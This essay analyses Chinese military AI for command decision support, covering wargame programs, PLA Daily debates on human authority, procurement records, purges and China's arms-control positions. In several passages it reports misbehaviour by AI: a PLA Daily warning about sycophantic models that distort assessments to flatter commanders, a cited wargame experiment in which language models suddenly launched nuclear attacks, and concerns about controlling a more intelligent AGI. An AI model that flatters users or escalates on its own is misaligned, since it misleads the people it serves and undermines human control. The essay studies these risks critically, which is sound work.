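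The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* also gives the 43 per cent figure, but says the system made decisions that much faster than experienced commanders, whereas in the other account people worked faster with the software's help. The figure is also ambiguous. If a decision used to take 100 seconds, "43 per cent faster" could mean that it now takes 57 seconds, or that the team makes 43 per cent more decisions in the same time, at about 70 seconds each.

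Speed and recall do not show that the decisions were good. A computer that stores every message should retain more than a tired officer, but it also has to detect false ones. A system that can handle jamming, which blocks information, may still fail when an enemy sends convincing false reports. With only five experts, one unusually slow officer could also noticeably change the average.

The two accounts disagree about whether the PLA uses the system. CW Pakistan calls it "reportedly deployed" and describes it as part of a command platform that can support battalion operations, while The Defense Post describes it as under test. Researchers can install software on such a platform without any battalion adopting it, and CW Pakistan names no unit that has adopted this system. The evidence suggests that it is a working prototype that gives advice while people still make the decisions.

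A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University has developed a comparable assistant, "Aiwu LLM+". According to Defense One, the assistant combines language models with data analysis to answer questions and plan tasks within command information systems.

### From game to command

Some of what these programs do is useful outside a game. They can give officers a capable opponent to train against, and Yin and colleagues hope they will offer commanders a variety of complete plans. A staff could test its plan for the bridge against a program a thousand times and discover that the northern battalion usually runs out of fuel. If the game's rules for fuel were accurate, that finding would be useful even if the program were never allowed to command real forces.

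However, the methods behind AlphaGo are poorly suited to wargames. Self-play works well when both sides have similar forces, because they can improve together. With unequal forces, the weaker side may not learn properly. Dice can make a sound attack fail or a foolish one succeed, so a program needs far more games to tell them apart. Plans can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that has learned to beat its latest opponent may lose to an earlier one. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and chance in wargames. Two of the learning experiments they describe used simplified, symmetrical battles, one between sides with the same mix of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and the other between two tanks.

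Real operations bring surprises that scenario designers left out. The survey lists a damaged bridge, bad weather, low morale and unexpected reinforcements as examples, and it found little research on how programs cope with them. A program trained only with an intact bridge might keep sending tanks towards a crossing that no longer exists. Rule-based programs are no safer, because their rules cover only what their developers foresaw.

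Later work has not removed these limits. *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor adaptability, simplistic strategies and high building costs as weaknesses of traditional wargame programs, and proposes combining language models with the older methods. The MiaoSuan team gave multiple-choice questions about recorded battles to people and to models that can read images. The people scored 79.9 overall and the best model 58.2. On questions that required judging the whole situation, the people scored 85.9 and the best model 37.5. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this test, so the gap does not show what current models can do.

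Even if a program won every wargame, its ability to command would be hard to measure. A wargame ends with a score, but a real commander may have to weigh a bridge against the lives of a battalion, with no set rule for comparing them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to match the ratings of wargame programs to the abilities command requires. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect and considers it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

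The early scores also come from programs that played alone, while most PLA writers want commanders and machines to decide together. A better test would give the same scenarios to officers alone, to a program alone and to officers using the program, and would include false reports to see who notices them. The MiaoSuan platform already hosts mixed teams of people and programs. The 2026 landing exercise may have come close to such a test, if its 43 per cent figure compares the same command team with and without the software.

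## Why PLA writers want a human to decide, and whether practice agrees

Most PLA writers who would let software assess a battle and draft plans still want a commander to make the final decision. Some of their reasons concern faults in current AI, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Reasons for keeping a human in charge

The oldest reason comes from Mao Zedong, who wrote in *On Protracted War* (1938) that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". The political scientist Jaehwan Lim reports in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that a contributor to *PLA Daily* made a similar argument in 2018, saying people would remain the "leading factor" in war however far AI advanced. But Mao was explaining how a poorly armed force could beat a better-armed one, and his principle does not settle who should approve a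 particular shot. A PLA writer could believe that people decide wars and still let an automatic air-defence battery fire without human approval, because people design the battery, decide where to put it and switch it on.

A more specific argument concerns responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 *PLA Daily* article whose author held that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A military court could not punish a program for shelling a village, as it could an officer. However, an officer can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target. Officers already answer for the minefields they order and for much of what their subordinates do, and an army could treat autonomous weapons the same way. The argument therefore shows that somebody must answer for each use of force, not that a human must approve each shot. An officer who approves a recommendation without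 weighing it can be held responsible but adds little human judgement.

On 31 December 2024, another *PLA Daily* contributor added creativity to the reasons for having a human decide. The contributor argued that commanders respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within predefined limits and seldom produces anything original (summarised in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*). That description fits a rule-based wargame program better than one that learns, such as AlphaGo. Three weeks later, *PLA Daily* printed an article by two National Defense University researchers who thought that large language models could form views "not without originality".

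The December contributor also wanted people to make final decisions to guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature", meaning that nobody can follow how the system reached its answer. This safeguard works only if the commander has another way to judge the answer. Suppose software recommends, without explanation, attacking a bridge from the south. A commander who has seen that the southern road is flooded can reject the plan, but one who knows only what the software displays has no basis for judging it. Human intuition is also opaque, and armies trust experienced officers largely because of their record. They could judge software by its record too, although good results in exercises may not carry over to war.

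The same contributor favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Carrying out a plan involves many decisions about targets and timing, so this model leaves more to the machine than it seems to. The contributor also noted that even autonomous missile-defence systems typically rely on human operators for the final decision. Under the 2019 three-level scheme, by contrast, machines would make most such decisions.

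In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* contributor warned about AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. The contributor argued that in war such a model could confirm a choice the commander has already made, distort its assessment to fit and ignore the alternatives. Liu Zhen reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the contributor called sycophancy a "severe threat" to command decisions and to how people and machines work together.

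This warning is a problem for those who rely on a human to catch the machine's errors, because the commander's agreement with the model proves very little if the model adjusts its answers to suit the commander's opinion. The best reply is that staff officers flatter generals too, and that software is easier to correct. A headquarters could have the model rank the plans before anyone tells it which one the commander prefers, or use a second model to generate arguments against the preferred plan.

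In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng look further ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the whole range of mental work. Rong and Hu, the wargaming specialist, are the National Defense University researchers who credited language models with some originality. They ask whether commanders could hand AGI the authority to fire. They write that the weapons will deter an enemy much less if commanders keep that authority, but that handing it over will let machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. They also ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said he had never seen a higher intelligence controlled by a lower one. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, but do not explain how people could achieve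 this if Hinton is right. One possible answer is that people can control a more intelligent system by limiting what it can access, keeping weapons disconnected from it, or declining to build it, though all three are hard to sustain when an enemy may be less careful. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical subjects such as procurement.

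Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent some of the miscalculations that start wars, but they fear that it would make leaders overconfident and reward whoever strikes first, and that countries that lag behind might send immature weapons into battle. They mention an experiment in which language models playing a wargame "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", even from a neutral posture. Human approval could stop an attack like that, but it offers little protection against an overconfident leader, because that leader would be the one giving the approval.

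Better AI could remove several of these reasons. Engineers can work on AI's lack of originality, its opacity and its tendency to flatter, and a writer who relies only on those faults should favour giving machines more authority as the faults shrink. Responsibility would remain a reason, because even a perfect program cannot stand trial. The belief that people are decisive would also remain, because it is a party principle and does not depend on how well machines perform. The problem of control would get worse as AI improved. Any case for keeping the final decision with people permanently, as the 2019 scheme does for strategy, has to rest on at least one of these last three reasons.

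### How often *PLA Daily* defends the commander's authority

Individual articles cannot show how common a view is. Lim tried to measure it by searching the full text of more than 145,000 articles that *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He counted an article as affirming the commander's final authority if it contained wording, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", that gave a person the last decision or the responsibility for it.

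| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |

The affirmations rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of the newspaper's AI coverage. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the coverage includes articles that have no reason to discuss who commands, such as those about repairing drones. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the affirmations grew only slightly faster than those articles did. *PLA Daily* now prints the claim much more often mainly because it prints much more about AI in command.

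The method has other limits, several of which Lim acknowledges. Keyword counts show how often certain wording appears but cannot replace a close reading of each article. A search for "human-in-the-loop" may pick up articles that only describe American policy. Counts from an official newspaper also cannot show what officers privately think.

*PLA Daily* most often prints the view that humans should hold command authority, but it has also printed others. It carried the 2019 scheme, and Takagi surveyed its 2023 articles and found forecasts that AI would come to dominate battlefield decisions. Lim treats the repeated claim of human authority as an institutional commitment, but goes too far in describing the newspaper as consistent whenever it deals with command authority.

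Contributors to the articles Lim studied defended human command in operational language, about battlefields and the chain of command, well over 20 times as often as in the language of party control. He warns against reading too much into this ratio. An argument about a commander's professional responsibility can also protect the officer corps' standing against algorithms or political officers.

### The substitution thesis

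Purchasing records suggest a different motive for bringing AI into command. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue in the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. The PLA may therefore be tempted to use decision-support systems in place of a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". This substitution thesis resembles the PLA's own complaint about the "five incapables", but adds that leaders may look to machines to make up for the weakness.

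The evidence comes from more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on in *China's Military AI Wish List*. In one, the PLA sought a system to help operational-level commanders plan their response to major events at home and abroad. In others, it sought software to predict political tension and social unrest from news and social media. Many contractors had only three to six months to deliver, for fairly small sums, which suggests that the projects were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell from the requests whether the PLA adopted what it paid for. In an article published by BusinessWorld, Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish that all the products had been built.

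The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants decision support, but weaker evidence of why it wants it. The ones the three researchers quote describe what the software should do and do not mention untrustworthy officers. Many armed forces with experienced commanders are buying similar systems. The researchers are more cautious in their longer study, where they write that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such software because it lacks trust in its officers' decisions.

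Lim objects that the PLA's own press rejects replacing commanders' judgement with AI. If leaders are doing this, he argues, they are imposing it on an institution that has insisted for years that commanders are irreplaceable. This is a good argument against the claim that leaders plan to give machines formal authority. It is weaker against Bresnick and his co-authors' thesis, which is about advice. A general can sign every order, as *PLA Daily* contributors demand, while relying on software for nearly all the thinking behind it. The newspaper also belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so its articles are poor evidence that the army disagrees with him.

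### The purges and the reports AI depends on

Lim's other objection concerns the purge of senior officers. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that both lost their seats on 28 August. The party expelled them in September. Zhang was the most senior officer with combat experience, from the 1979 war with Vietnam, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

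Only two of the commission's seven seats are filled. Xi holds one, and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection, holds the other. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that a meeting of the party's Central Committee in late October promoted Zhang to the Politburo, but that he remained the only commission member besides Xi. By early December 2026 the party had announced no new members. James Char, a specialist on the PLA in Singapore, told The Straits Times that he did not expect the party to fill the seats until its next congress, which China Military's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026) places in the second half of 2027. Lim had argued in August that a single Central Committee meeting could refill the commission and that Xi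 seemed willing to tolerate the vacancies, which is consistent with the outcome of the October meeting.

Replacements have arrived faster below the commission. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that by August newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that by November observers had identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and their seats at a meeting in Beijing. The PLA still has commanders despite the purge, but many are new to their posts. The removals of 2026 came too late to explain the software requests of 2023 and 2024, although earlier purges were under way by then.

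According to Lim, the purges may distort the information that decision-support software needs. A brigade commander who has watched several superiors disappear might try to avoid trouble by reporting that 95 per cent of the brigade's vehicles run when only 70 per cent do. Planning software that uses this figure could give the brigade a task it cannot perform. A model later trained on years of such reports would overestimate what every brigade can do. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had already described subordinates who filter intelligence to suit the leadership.

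Lim expects the danger to be greatest in systems that use readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records. A program that finds ships in satellite images depends mostly on sensors, so a dishonest officer affects it much less. The systems most at risk are therefore those that would help senior leaders judge their own forces. According to the substitution thesis, these are also the systems those leaders want most.

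The PLA itself worries about false reporting. In disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found some 340 *PLA Daily* articles about data for AI, with the annual number rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet he found no article that connected officers' fear of the purges with bad data for military AI. Lim leaves open whether contributors haven't noticed the connection or know they cannot publish it, because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign.

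He identifies a plausible incentive but gives no example of a PLA system that false reports have misled. Officers in many armies exaggerate readiness even without a purge, and Chinese defenders of the campaign say that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective. Software could also help expose false reports. If a brigade claims that 95 per cent of its vehicles run but orders fuel for only two-thirds of them, a program that compares the two records could flag the mismatch. That would help only if headquarters wanted to know and the brigade had not also falsified its fuel orders.

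### Delegation and party control

The purges also bear on the older question of how far the party can let junior officers act on their own. A brigade commander can order a battalion to take a bridge by dawn and let it choose the method, or can dictate every company's route. Delegation works better when surprises occur or radio links fail, but it requires senior leaders to trust their subordinates. In the PLA that trust must be political as well as professional, because the party claims "absolute leadership" over the army and political commissars share authority with commanders.

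Probasco and colleagues point out that AI decision-support systems can centralise command. One request they found was for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft or drones over distances greater than 200 miles. With enough sensors and links, a headquarters could follow each company towards the bridge and redirect it without consulting the battalion's officers. Leaders who doubt those officers might like the idea. But the arrangement fails if the enemy cuts the links, and any error at headquarters reaches every unit at once.

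The same technology could support delegation. A battalion with its own assistant, like the one researchers tested in a simulated landing in 2026, could keep planning when jamming cut it off from the brigade. Party leaders might accept more local initiative if the software held the battalion to limits they had set in advance. The battalion could then act without headquarters, though it would still depend on whoever wrote the limits.

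CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralised decision-making may prevent the PLA from making good use of decision support. Advice that arrives in seconds is of little use to an officer who must wait an hour for permission to follow it. The purchasing records don't show whether the PLA will keep decisions centralised or delegate them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, for instance, describes a request for a system that would use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Either a distant headquarters or a company commander on the spot could operate it.

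### China's positions abroad

Chinese diplomats also call for human control, in terms that leave the PLA considerable freedom. In July 2022 China submitted a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons to United Nations talks in Geneva. The paper gives five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
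- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon appears to be unacceptable only if it has all five features on the list, so very few would qualify. An air-defence battery that selects and fires at targets by itself falls outside the definition as long as an officer can switch it off. The paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war. Supervised autonomy, with a human on the loop, meets that standard, and most of the tactical authority that the 2019 scheme gives to machines would too, provided that people could still intervene.

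China's commitment on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, the two agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. This matches the view of PLA writers who reserve such choices for political leaders. The statement covers only the decision, so it does not restrict the use of AI to detect a missile launch, estimate the damage or recommend a response. It also has no provisions for verifying compliance.
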